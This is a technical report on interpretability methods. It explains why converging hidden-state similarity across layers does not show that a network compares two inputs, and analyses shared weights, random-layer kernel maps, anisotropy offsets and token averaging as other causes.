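# Why converging activations do not show that a neural network is comparing two inputs

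## What layer-by-layer similarity measures and what a comparison requires

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes the new list on. The list a layer produces for an input is called the input's hidden state at that layer. A list of n numbers defines a vector, or arrow, in n-dimensional space, so researchers measure the angles and distances between hidden states.

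In many of these measurements, a researcher runs two inputs through the network, such as an English question and its Chinese translation, and plots how similar their hidden states are at each layer. The similarity often rises, and someone who knows that the two questions mean the same thing may interpret the rise as the stage where the network compares them. Whether the curve supports that interpretation depends on what it measures and what we mean by comparing.

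### Similarity curves and probes

Most recent measurements of this kind come from transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a hidden state for each one. In every layer, a step called attention brings a weighted average of information from other tokens into each token's state. A second step processes each token's state separately, and the layer adds the results to the state that came in. A text of twenty tokens therefore has twenty hidden states per layer, but a similarity score is calculated from one vector per text, so researchers usually take the last token's state or average all of them.

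The most common score is the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and |u| is the length of u. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In this report, "convergence" means a rise in this score with depth, not the convergence of training.

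Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, plotted such curves for the language models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They used the last token's state on reasoning and mathematics problems in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. For the same problem in two languages, the cosine rose to a plateau in the middle layers and fell towards the output. For two different problems in one language, it fell and then rose. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LinguaMap*, averaged over tokens instead and also found high similarity across the middle layers. In Qwen-3-32B, English prompts and their Spanish or French versions had a cosine near 0.99 from layer 6 to layer 55.

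Instead of using cosine, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, measured whether sentences that are nearest neighbours in one set of hidden states are also close neighbours in another. By this measure, randomly paired sentences score 0 at every layer. English sentences and their paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3 score low in the early layers and high in the central ones. They attribute the low early scores to differences in words and word order, and the high central scores to the network having combined the words of each sentence into a meaning, which paraphrases share.

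The other familiar curve comes from probes, which are small classifiers that a researcher trains to predict some property from the hidden states of one layer. Often a probe is linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and applies a threshold. Its accuracy on fresh examples measures how decodable the property is at that layer. In *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space* (2026), a linear probe predicts a relational property at successive layers, namely whether the current token and the previous one lie in the same paragraph. The paper presents this as a check on representations and keeps it separate from its interventions. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) went further in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* and left probes out of their study of search models. They argue that because the classifier sits outside the model, its success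 is only a correlation and is hard to connect with what the model does.

The inference at issue, written out, is short:

- Premise: between layer m and layer n, the hidden states of paired inputs become more similar, or a probe becomes better at telling "same" pairs from "different" pairs.
- Conclusion: between layer m and layer n, the network compares the two inputs.

The three similarity studies interpret their curves as stages in the processing of each single input. None concludes that the network is comparing two inputs. That conclusion would be false in their experiments, because the network never received both inputs at once.

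*Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, comes closer to testing for a comparison. Deng gave language models two sentences in one text and trained linear probes to tell whether the sentences were paraphrases. The probes did best at middle depth (layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B), and Deng concludes that "the circuit is mid-depth". Deng's controls support part of that claim, but the probes' peak alone would support very little of it.

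### Three ways to run a pair

In the simplest arrangement, the researcher runs the network on input a, records its hidden states, and then does the same for input b in a separate run. The hidden state for a at layer 20 does not depend on b. The researcher's script computes the similarity between the two sets of states after the network has finished.

A twin encoder, also called a Siamese network or bi-encoder, runs each input separately through the same weights. A readout (the component that turns hidden states into a score or an answer) then computes a score from the two resulting vectors. *Domain-Adaptive and Scalable Dense Retrieval for Content-Based Recommendation* (2026) gives the usual form for search, in which the score is the dot product of a query vector and a document vector. (The general form also allows two encoders with different weights.) The design is popular because a search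 service can compute the document vectors in advance and store them. Since a stored vector is computed before the query arrives, it cannot contain anything about that query, which shows that the network has no exchange, meaning no internal path by which the state of one input can affect the state of the other.

In the joint arrangement, the network reads both inputs as one sequence. A transformer that scores pairs this way is called a cross-encoder, and its attention can carry information from the tokens of one input to the tokens of the other at every layer. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) writes the state as a function of the joined text and notes that it depends on the specific pair, so it can't be computed beforehand. *Poly-encoders* (2019) likewise notes that, in conversation, only the cross-encoder can form a representation of the input that is sensitive to the candidate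 reply. This takes more computing time. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) explains that matching M texts against N others takes M + N runs with a bi-encoder, while a cross-encoder needs a run for every pair.

When a model reads two inputs together, information may flow between them in only one direction. In language models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a comes first, the tokens of b can take in information about a, but the states of a's tokens are the same as they would be without b. In cross-encoders built on BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole text at once, information can flow both ways, and Vast and colleagues find that transfers from query to document and from document to query matter equally.

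The same pretrained model can be fine-tuned to encode two inputs separately or to read them together. *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (2019) did both with BERT, producing one ranker that takes the cosine of separate query and document encodings and another that reads the query and document together. *MICE* (2026) uses a hybrid architecture in which the lower layers encode the query and document independently, and the query takes in information from the document only in the upper layers. If the two states converge in the lower layers of such a model, an exchange of information between them cannot be the reason. Interpreting any similarity curve therefore requires knowing how the researcher ran the two inputs through the model.

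### Three conditions for a comparison

A computation inside a network is a comparison of a and b, in the sense used from here on, if it meets three conditions:

1. It has access to both inputs.
2. Its result depends on their relation: it comes out one way for "same" pairs and another way for "different" pairs (or for relevant and irrelevant ones).
3. Later layers, or the readout, use that result.

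Two separate runs fail the first condition, access to both inputs, at every layer. A twin encoder fails it everywhere except in the final score, which meets all three conditions because it is computed from both vectors, varies with their relation and is the system's output. Putting both inputs in one sequence guarantees only that access is possible from the first attention step on.

A model can process two sentences together and still fail to tell whether they mean the same thing. Deng tested cross-encoders, which take both sentences in one sequence, on 900 pairs of English sentences that share nearly all their words. Some pairs are paraphrases and others are not; swapping the cities in "flights from New York to Florida", for example, changes the meaning. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase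 pair, so guessing gives 0.5. One cross-encoder, BGE-reranker-large, reached 0.940. Two others, trained to judge whether a passage answers a search query, reached only 0.545 and 0.558, no better than encoders that process the sentences separately. Deng describes joint scoring as "necessary, not sufficient" for recognizing paraphrases.

The third condition, that the network later uses the relation, is the one researchers most easily skip. Large networks compute many quantities, and some of them will track sameness without affecting what the network does. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a language model's judgement as two steps, encoding cues into an internal representation and turning that representation into an answer, and reports that models often represent more than their answers show. Deng's results for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B look like a case of this. A linear probe told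 paraphrases from non-paraphrases with an AUC of 0.897 and 0.915, but the models' yes-or-no answers to Deng's prompts reached only 0.614 and 0.606. This gap doesn't show that the models ignore the relation, since a badly chosen prompt can also produce poor answers, and later layers might use the relation for something else, such as predicting the next word. Whether the models use it remains open, because Deng did not change the internal state and observe the effect on the output.

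### The mixed difference

The first two conditions have a partial mathematical test. Let g(a, b) be any quantity in the network: one number, or a whole hidden state. Choose a second value for each input, a' and b', run all four combinations, and compute the mixed difference:

D = g(a, b) − g(a', b) − g(a, b') + g(a', b')

D measures whether the effect of swapping a for a' depends on which b stands beside it. Suppose that it does not, because g is a sum of one part for each input, g(a, b) = p(a) + q(b). Then

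D = p(a) + q(b) − p(a') − q(b) − p(a) − q(b') + p(a') + q(b') = 0

and everything cancels. The converse holds too. If D is zero for every choice of values, then fixing a' and b' gives g(a, b) = g(a, b') + g(a', b) − g(a', b'), which is again a part for a plus a part for b.

Statisticians call a quantity that cannot be split in this way a non-additive interaction. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) tests for one with the same expression, evaluated at the four corners of a rectangle. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) explains that in a simple feedforward network, interactions arise at hidden units with a nonlinear activation function, and that weighted sums alone never produce them.

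Now take a twin encoder at any layer before the score. Its complete state consists of two blocks, h(a) and h(b). The first block does not change with b and the second does not change with a, so D is zero for both. It is zero at layer 1 and at layer 40, and it stays zero however far the two blocks have converged. The score behaves differently. With e for the final encoding and the dot product as the score, the four terms factor into

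D = (e(a) − e(a')) · (e(b) − e(b'))

which is in general not zero. Cosine gives the same formula with every vector scaled to length 1. The interaction between the inputs thus arises in one place, the readout.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, used this four-term expression to work out which words in two sentences account for a twin encoder's similarity score. For a' and b' they used neutral reference inputs, which were sequences of padding tokens, and they shifted all encodings so that the references' encodings were the zero vector. Any score that involves a reference is then zero, so three of the four terms are zero and D equals the score itself. They then rewrote D as an integral over its mixed second derivative, which divides the score exactly among pairs of features, one from each sentence. They note that the starting expression applies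 to any model with two inputs and that only the final step relies on the twin architecture. Because the shift changes the models' scores, they had to fine-tune the models again.

A nonzero D is necessary for a result to indicate sameness. Let s and t be two different values that each input can take. If a result is higher for both "same" pairs, (s, s) and (t, t), than for both "different" pairs, (s, t) and (t, s), then the "same" pairs have the larger sum and D is positive. If the result is lower for both "same" pairs, D is negative. The plain difference a − b is additive, so its D is zero, even though it equals zero exactly when the inputs are equal. For different inputs, it is positive or negative depending on their order, so a further nonlinear step has to discard the sign before the network has a quantity that means "different".

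Deng's probes make it very probable that the network has computed something about the pair by middle depth. A linear probe on the state of a joint run only adds up weighted coordinates. If the state were additive, the probe's score would be additive too, and it could beat guessing only through clues in the single sentences. Deng checked for such clues by training the same kind of probe on the two separately encoded sentences, and it stayed near chance (0.473 for Llama 3 8B). These results do not show whether the network finished the computation at middle depth or several layers earlier, or whether anything later depends on it.

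However, a nonzero D is not sufficient for a comparison. *How does this interaction affect me?* uses the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂) as its example of an interaction. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose each input is +1 or −1. The function gives 2 for (+1, +1) and 0 for the other three pairs, so D is 2. But (−1, −1) is a "same" pair, and it gets the same value as the "different" pairs. The function detects whether both inputs are positive, which is a property of the pair but a different one from whether the inputs match.

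In a transformer that reads both inputs jointly, a nonzero D is even easier to get. Attention normalizes its weights over all the tokens available to it, so more weight on one input's tokens means less on the other's. Its output is a ratio whose numerator and denominator each contain a term for a and a term for b, and such a ratio is generally not additive. Almost any state computed by attending to both inputs will therefore show an interaction, whether or not the network is comparing them.

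### A network that converges first and compares last

A very small network keeps the two things apart. Each input x is either +1 or −1, and its hidden state has two coordinates, (x, c). The first coordinate carries the input along unchanged. The second starts at 0, and each of the layers 1 to 3 adds 1 to it, regardless of the input. The network treats a and b separately through layer 3, just as a twin encoder would. For a "different" pair the two states are (1, c) and (−1, c), so their cosine is

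(c² − 1) / (c² + 1)

| Layer | State of +1 | State of −1 | Cosine, "same" pair | Cosine, "different" pair | D of the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The cosine between two opposite inputs rises from −1 to 0.8, although no information passes between them. Averaged over all four possible pairs, the cosine climbs from 0 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, a smooth curve that could be mistaken for a matching stage. The inputs themselves are unchanged, and a linear probe can read x from the first coordinate at every layer.

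Layer 4 is the first to receive both states. It adds their first coordinates and takes the absolute value, |a + b|, which is 2 for "same" pairs and 0 for "different" ones, and the network answers "same" if the result exceeds 1. With a = b = +1 and a' = b' = −1, the mixed difference is

|1 + 1| − |−1 + 1| − |1 − 1| + |−1 − 1| = 2 − 0 − 0 + 2 = 4

All three conditions first hold in layer 4. The sum a + b within that layer is not enough, because it takes the values 2, 0, 0 and −2, which give D = 2 − 0 − 0 − 2 = 0. The sum draws on both inputs, but taking its absolute value is what produces a result about their relation. Patching confirms that the network processes the inputs separately before layer 4 combines them. Replacing b's state at layer 2 with one from another run does not change a's states. It can change only b's state at layer 3 and, through it, what layer 4 computes.

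The cosine has a nonzero mixed difference because it is computed from both states. This difference is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 at layer 0 and 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.4 at layer 3. The researcher's formula, not the network, does the comparing at layers 0 to 3, and it separates "same" from "different" less well as the states converge.

In the published curves, matched pairs draw together while unmatched pairs move apart. A small change to the example produces the same pattern, although every state still depends on a single input. Each input now has a meaning m and a wording w, each +1 or −1, and the state at layer k is (k·m, w), so meaning counts for more at each layer. Two inputs with the same meaning but different wording then have cosines of 0, 0.6 and 0.8 at layers 1, 2 and 3. Two inputs with different meanings but the same wording have cosines of 0, −0.6 and −0.8. These curves separate much as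 those of Shao and colleagues do on the way to the middle layers.

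## How shared weights make any two inputs converge

A deterministic network computes the same hidden states every time it runs on the same input, so the hidden states of two identical inputs have a cosine similarity of 1 at every layer. This happens because the network does the same arithmetic twice, without comparing the inputs.

Different inputs also go through the same arithmetic, and in many networks this alone makes their states more similar. The effect is clearest before training, when the weights (the numbers by which a layer multiplies its inputs) are still random. An untrained network has no information about which inputs match, and if the researcher runs the two inputs separately, neither can affect the other. Even so, the cosine similarity between the states of two unrelated inputs can rise from 0 to 0.74 in five layers.

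### One random layer

Let u and v be the hidden states of a and b at some layer. Each has n coordinates whose squares average 1, and the cosine between the two states is ρ. The next layer consists of many neurons. Each neuron has its own list of weights w and computes two weighted sums,

x = w · u for input a, and y = w · v for input b.

It then applies an activation function φ, such as ReLU, to each sum. Suppose the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Then x and y each have variance 1, and their correlation is

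E[xy] = (u · v) / n = ρ

where E stands for the average over the random weights. The two sums are correlated because the same w multiplies both states. Each is also a sum of many small independent terms, so together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve very closely.

The new states are the lists of φ(x) and φ(y) over all the neurons. In a wide layer, averages over neurons come close to their expected values, so the new cosine is

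κ(ρ) = E[φ(x) φ(y)]

on a scale for φ that makes E[φ(x)²] equal to 1. Joudaki and Hofmann (2024), in *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks*, call κ the kernel map. The cosine at one layer determines the cosine at the next, and nothing else about the inputs matters. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, proved a related result for Gaussian weights that holds at any width: the distribution of the outputs depends on the inputs only through their lengths and dot products. Whether two sentences mean the same thing can therefore influence the curve only through the angle at which their states start out.

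Without an activation function, the cosine would stay close to ρ. ReLU raises it. When x and y have opposite signs, their product is negative and pulls the average down, but ReLU sets one of the two to zero, so the negative products disappear while the products of two positive sums remain. The resulting formula is

κ(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π

which Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, trace back to work by Cho and Saul in 2009. For two states at a right angle, ρ = 0 and the formula gives 1/π, or about 0.32. Putting 0.32 back in gives 0.49, and the next three layers give 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74.

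The climb depends on the shared weights. If a and b go through two ReLU networks with different random weights, x and y are independent whatever ρ is, and the cosine is κ(0) = 0.32 after every layer, even if a and b are the same input. It is above zero because ReLU outputs are never negative, so any two lists of them overlap somewhat. When the networks share weights, any cosine above 0.32 comes from that sharing.

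In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Liang, Zhang and colleagues initialised one model 25 times with different random weights, ran the same data through every copy and plotted the outputs. Each copy's outputs formed a separate cluster, which they call a cone. The outputs within each cluster had converged on a direction set mostly by that copy's weights.

### Where the similarity ends up

Joudaki and Hofmann proved that when a network applies κ layer after layer, the cosine approaches a single limit that is never negative and does not depend on the starting cosine. Their theorem assumes infinitely wide layers, independent random weights, no biases (constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums), a nonlinear activation function scaled as described above, and a starting cosine strictly between −1 and 1. Two numbers determine the kind of limit and how the cosine approaches it: κ(0), the cosine that one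 layer gives to two states at a right angle, and κ'(1), the slope of κ at 1.

| κ(0) | κ'(1) | Limit of the cosine | Approach | Activation functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 0 | exponential | tanh, SELU |
| above 0 | below 1 | 1 | exponential | sigmoid |
| above 0 | exactly 1 | 1 | slower than exponential | exponential function, ReLU |
| above 0 | above 1 | between 0 and 1 | exponential | GELU (0.76), ELU (0.60) |

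κ(0) is the square of the activation function's average output. If that average isn't zero, each layer pushes all states in a common direction. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetric about zero, has an average of 0 and gives no such push. The slope κ'(1) concerns two inputs that are almost identical: one layer multiplies the small quantity 1 − ρ by roughly κ'(1). If the slope is above 1, nearly identical inputs move apart, and the cosine cannot settle at 1. GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, has a slope of 1.07, and its cosines settle at 0.76.

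Sigmoid is the extreme case, with outputs that all lie between 0 and 1. The theorem's constants for it are κ(0) = 0.85 and κ'(1) = 0.15, so two states at a right angle have a cosine of 0.85 after one layer and at least 0.977 after two. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, random inputs to a sigmoid network reached an average cosine of 0.99 after two layers.

The table above departs from Joudaki and Hofmann's paper in its treatment of ReLU. They group ReLU with sigmoid, as a function for which the cosine approaches 1 exponentially fast, and list its κ'(1) as 0.95. But differentiating the ReLU formula gives

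κ'(ρ) = 1 − arccos(ρ) / π

and since arccos(1) = 0, the slope at 1 is exactly 1. Their figure may come from cutting off an infinite series. They write κ as a sum of powers of ρ, and the terms of ReLU's series up to the 26th power do give a slope of 0.95.

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, had already proved that the slope is 1 and worked out the speed. After a large number ℓ of layers,

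1 − ρ ≈ 9π² / (2ℓ²)

At layer 100, this formula gives about 0.004, and multiplying 1 − ρ by 0.95 at each layer would give about 0.006, so the error is hard to notice. At layer 1,000, the formula gives 0.00004, while multiplying by 0.95 at each layer would give less than 10⁻²². Very deep ReLU networks therefore keep their inputs distinguishable through many more layers than the paper's classification implies.

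Researchers knew parts of this before the general theorem. Murray, Abrol and Tanner (2021), in *Activation Function Design for Deep Networks*, review work that Poole and colleagues began in 2016 and Schoenholz and colleagues continued in 2017. These earlier researchers varied the variance of the random weights and biases and found two regimes. In the ordered regime, the slope at 1 is below 1 and the cosine of every pair tends to 1. In the chaotic regime, the slope is above 1, and even nearly identical inputs move apart until their cosine reaches a limit below 1. The boundary between them, where the slope is 1, is called the "edge of chaos", and networks that start near it train faster. The activation function therefore fixes the limit only for a given scale of weights and biases. For example, tanh sends the cosine to 0 in Joudaki and Hofmann's setting, which has no biases, but to 1 when there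 are biases and the weights are small enough.

Modern networks add two components that the basic theorem leaves out. One is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Joudaki and Hofmann model it with a strength r between 0 and 1 and obtain

κ_res(ρ) = (1 − r²) κ(ρ) + r²ρ

The residual path leaves the limit unchanged but slows the approach to it. If r² is 0.5, five ReLU layers raise the cosine from 0 to 0.52 instead of 0.74. In their model the residual path has its own random weights, whereas in real networks it usually passes the state along unchanged. Hayou and colleagues analysed the unweighted version for ReLU and found that 1 − ρ still shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ².

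The other component is normalisation. RMS normalisation rescales a state to a standard length, and layer normalisation first subtracts the average of the state's coordinates. In a very wide network, neither one changes κ if it comes just before the activation function, and RMS normalisation doesn't change it afterwards either. Layer normalisation after the activation function does, because it removes the common push. The map becomes

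[κ(ρ) − κ(0)] / [1 − κ(0)]

and for ReLU the limit moves from 1 to 0. Two states with a cosine of 0.5 then go to 0.43 and 0.36 in the next two layers, where plain ReLU would have taken them to 0.61 and 0.68. So the position of one normalisation step can decide whether a similarity curve rises or falls, in networks that know nothing about their inputs.

### Layers of finite width

Real layers have a finite number of neurons, so the cosine after a random layer is itself partly random. Liang and colleagues proved a theorem for this situation. It concerns two fixed states u and v, with u being r times as long as v, and one ReLU layer with d neurons. The weights and biases are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. If

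cos(u, v) < 2 / (r + 1/r)

then the cosine after the layer is higher than before with probability at least 1 − O(1/d). In other words, the chance of an exception shrinks at least in proportion to 1/d as the layer gets wider.

The condition on the cosine is mild for states of similar length. With r = 1 the cosine only has to be below 1, and with r = 2 it has to be below 0.8. The condition is needed because of the biases. If two states point the same way but one is twice as long, adding the same bias vector to both outputs turns the shorter one more, so their cosine drops below 1. Liang and colleagues consider the condition plausible in practice because random layers of this kind keep the lengths of states nearly constant.

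The theorem covers a single layer and does not give the size of the increase it proves. Experiments in the same paper measure the effect after many layers. For a ResNet (an image network with residual connections) with random weights, the average cosine between the outputs for two inputs was 0.99. Convergence also occurred when the inputs were random noise. Networks without an activation function showed little convergence, as one would expect from the single-layer formula.

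In an untrained network, the activations for any two pictures can reach a cosine similarity of 0.99, the same value Tamo and colleagues measured between prompts and their translations. That value is informative only when compared with the cosine similarity for unrelated prompts in the same model and layer.

Narrow layers can strengthen the convergence. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, studied tanh networks at the edge of chaos, where infinitely wide layers preserve small distances between inputs. At finite width, each layer multiplies the squared distance by a random factor. If that factor were 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average over many networks would stay the same. But a typical network gets about as many of each, and 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99, so distances shrink in most networks. For layers of 64 neurons, Caesar's results put the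 squared distance after 96 layers at about 8 per cent of its starting value. Burkholz and Dubatovka found that the average cosine in random ReLU networks also rises towards 1 at finite width, with more variation between networks when the layers are narrower.

Convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, are a partial exception. Nachum and colleagues passed pairs of natural images through one random convolutional layer with ReLU, and the cosines barely changed. They attribute this to the large patches of nearly uniform colour in such images. When the inputs were random Gaussian arrays, the cosines followed the ReLU formula. The worked numbers above therefore apply well to fully connected layers but only loosely to other designs.

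### Why this applies to transformers

A twin encoder shares its weights between inputs by design, and a transformer extends this sharing to every token. After attention, each layer applies a small fully connected network, which *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes as shared by all the tokens. The fifth token of one text and the ninth token of another therefore go through the same weight matrices and activation function, as do two tokens of the same text.

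The derivation for one random layer therefore applies to this step whether the two inputs are run separately or joined in one sequence. A cross-encoder lets the inputs exchange information, but it doesn't remove the convergence that would have happened without that exchange. If the states of a and b converge in a joint run, the natural control is to run a and b separately and see how much of the rise in similarity remains.

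Attention complicates the mathematics. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) tracks the average dot product between token positions through an untrained transformer, much as κ does for separate inputs. Its closed formula assumes very wide layers, equal dot products between all pairs of tokens, and attention that weights every token equally. Attention also makes tokens more similar by averaging them. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) shows that the states in an untrained transformer can end up perfectly aligned unless the designer scales down what each layer adds.

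### The gap between matched and unmatched pairs

Shared weights can explain why a similarity curve rises. They do much less to explain why the curves of matched and unmatched pairs separate. Suppose that matched inputs start with a cosine of 0.5, perhaps because paraphrases have some words in common, and unmatched inputs start at 0. Random ReLU layers then produce these values:

| Layer | Unmatched pair | Matched pair | Gap |
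|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Both cosines rise, and the gap shrinks at every layer. This holds for any two starting values. The slope κ'(ρ) = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π reaches 1 only at ρ = 1 and is smaller everywhere else, so the difference between two cosines after a layer is always smaller than the difference before it. Smooth activation functions at the edge of chaos behave in a similar way. By Caesar's formula, a pair that starts with 1 − ρ = ε has

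1 − ρ ≈ ε / (1 + cεℓ)

after ℓ layers, where c is a constant that depends on the activation function and the scale of the weights. For large ℓ this approaches 1/(cℓ), which no longer contains the starting value.

A researcher who plots only matched pairs may therefore see a rise in similarity that unrelated pairs would show too. Random ReLU layers cannot widen the gap between matched and unmatched pairs. They also cannot produce the fall in similarity that Shao and colleagues measured between different problems, because κ(ρ) is greater than ρ for every ρ below 1.

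The argument is weaker for activation functions whose slope at 1 is above 1. With GELU, identical inputs keep a similarity of 1 while every other pair approaches 0.76. If the "same" pairs in an experiment are exact copies and the "different" pairs start at 0.95, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.24 in an untrained network. Two pairs of non-identical inputs can also separate for a while if both start close to 1. But GELU's slope is at most 1.07 between 0 and 1, so their gap grows by no more than 7 per cent per layer, and it closes again as both pairs approach the same limit. Experiments that use paraphrases or translations as the "same" pairs avoid the problem of exact copies.

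For ReLU, κ always increases with ρ, so if one pair is more similar than another at one layer, it is still more similar at the next. In an infinitely wide network, the AUC of a classifier that scores pairs by their cosine would therefore be the same at every layer, even as the raw gap shrinks towards zero. A sentence's nearest neighbours would also stay the same, provided all the states have equal length. The neighbour measure that Acevedo and colleagues used would not change with depth in such a network, so something else must cause its rise in DeepSeek-V3.

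That source need not be a comparison, since amplifying meaning at every layer was enough to widen the gap in the earlier example with meaning and wording. There is no reason to expect random weights to favour meaning over wording, but trained weights may. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified network, training can make inputs with the same label more aligned as they pass through the layers.

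Training can also undo the convergence that a network starts with. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.56 between the outputs of a trained ResNet, compared with 0.99 for the random one. In trained language models, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that the average cosine between different prompts stays roughly level across the layers, at about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Pythia. The kernel map therefore doesn't predict the curve of a trained model. To measure how much convergence the architecture alone produces, a researcher can still run the same pairs through a copy of the model with fresh random weights.

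## How offsets, pooling and attention averaging raise similarity

In many trained models, the hidden states for unrelated inputs have cosine similarities above 0.9, partly because all the states contain a common vector. Averaging raises the similarity further, both when the researcher averages a text's token states into one vector and when attention averages them inside the network. None of this requires the network to check whether two inputs match.

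### A vector common to all states

Suppose that every hidden state is the sum of a vector m, which is the same for all inputs, and an individual part e:

h(a) = m + e(a), and h(b) = m + e(b)

Suppose also that the individual parts have equal lengths and lie at right angles to m and, for unrelated inputs, to each other. Independent random vectors in thousands of dimensions come close to this. The dot product of the two states is then |m|², and each state has squared length |m|² + |e|². Writing r for |m|²/|e|² gives

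cos = r / (1 + r)

The cosine is r/(1 + r), so it is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 when r is 0.25, 1 and 4. If each layer adds more of the common vector, r grows and the states of any two inputs converge. This happened in the small network that added 1 to its second coordinate at every layer. Its r rose from 0 to 1, 4 and 9, and its average cosine rose from 0 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

For matched inputs the individual parts may themselves be similar. If their cosine is s, the states have the cosine

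cos = (r + s) / (1 + r)

and the gap between matched and unmatched pairs is s/(1 + r). With s = 0.5, raising r from 0.25 to 4 lifts the matched pairs from 0.6 to 0.9 and the unmatched pairs from 0.2 to 0.8. Both curves rise and the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, although nothing has happened to the individual parts. An offset that shrinks with depth has the opposite effect on both curves. If matched pairs rise while unmatched pairs fall, as in the curves of Shao and colleagues on the way to the middle layers, a changing offset cannot be the whole explanation, and s must have risen too.

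Researchers use the term anisotropy for the crowding of states into a narrow cone. A high average cosine between unrelated inputs always implies that their states share a common direction, because the expected dot product of two independently chosen states, each rescaled to length 1, is the squared length of the average rescaled state. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) studied three models trained on program code. They measured the cosine of 10,000 random pairs of programs, and the length of the average state divided by the average length of the states. In CodeLlama-7B, the cosine ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 across layers and the ratio from 0.85 to 0.99. Squaring the ratio gives 0.72 to 0.98, nearly the same range as the cosine.

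### How similar unrelated inputs are in trained models

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured the cosine of 5,000 random pairs of hidden states in 21 language models. *Lost in State Space* (2026) used ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats, pizza and quantum mechanics, to study Mamba, a language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. The table combines some of their results with results for code models and prompts.

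| Model | Vectors compared | Cosine of unrelated inputs | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | last token of each prompt | about 0.2 | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* |
| Pythia-6.9B | last token of each prompt | about 0.8 | the same |
| CodeLlama-7B | average over a program's tokens | 0.74 to 0.97 | Diera and colleagues |
| StarEncoder | average over a program's tokens | 0.94 to 0.98 | the same |
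| XGLM-4.5B | random hidden states | 0.90 | Holmström and colleagues |
| OPT-6.7B, Qwen3-8B | random hidden states | 0.99 | the same |
| Mamba | running state after the last token | about 0.9999 | *Lost in State Space* |
| Mamba | average over the token outputs | 0.453 | the same |

The two Mamba rows use the same sentences and model, so the choice of vector alone can move the baseline from 0.45 to almost 1. The running states for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

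The choice of measure also matters. The cosines in the first two rows stay level with depth, but *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* found that the distances between neighbouring states grew. The states moved apart because they got longer, while the typical angle between them stayed the same.

To correct for the baseline, c₀, *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) estimates it from unrelated question pairs and finds values above 0.90 in several Qwen models. It uses 1 − c₀ as the denominator of its correction. With c − c₀ as the numerator, the corrected score is

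(c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

and in the offset model this is exactly s, the similarity of the individual parts. A cosine of 0.99 between a prompt and its translation, the value that Tamo and colleagues measured in Qwen-3-32B, corresponds to a corrected score of 0.9 if unrelated prompts have a cosine of 0.90. If unrelated prompts have a cosine of 0.98, the corrected score is 0.5, and at 0.99 it is 0.

### When a single token supplies the offset

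The common vector can come from one position in the text. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) averaged the token states of short inputs in several left-to-right language models and got cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random ones. The first token's activation was so large that it dominated the average whatever the text was about.

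The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Let the first token's state be the same in every text and K times as long as the others, and let the remaining n tokens have unrelated states of length 1. The cosine of two such averages is

K² / (K² + n)

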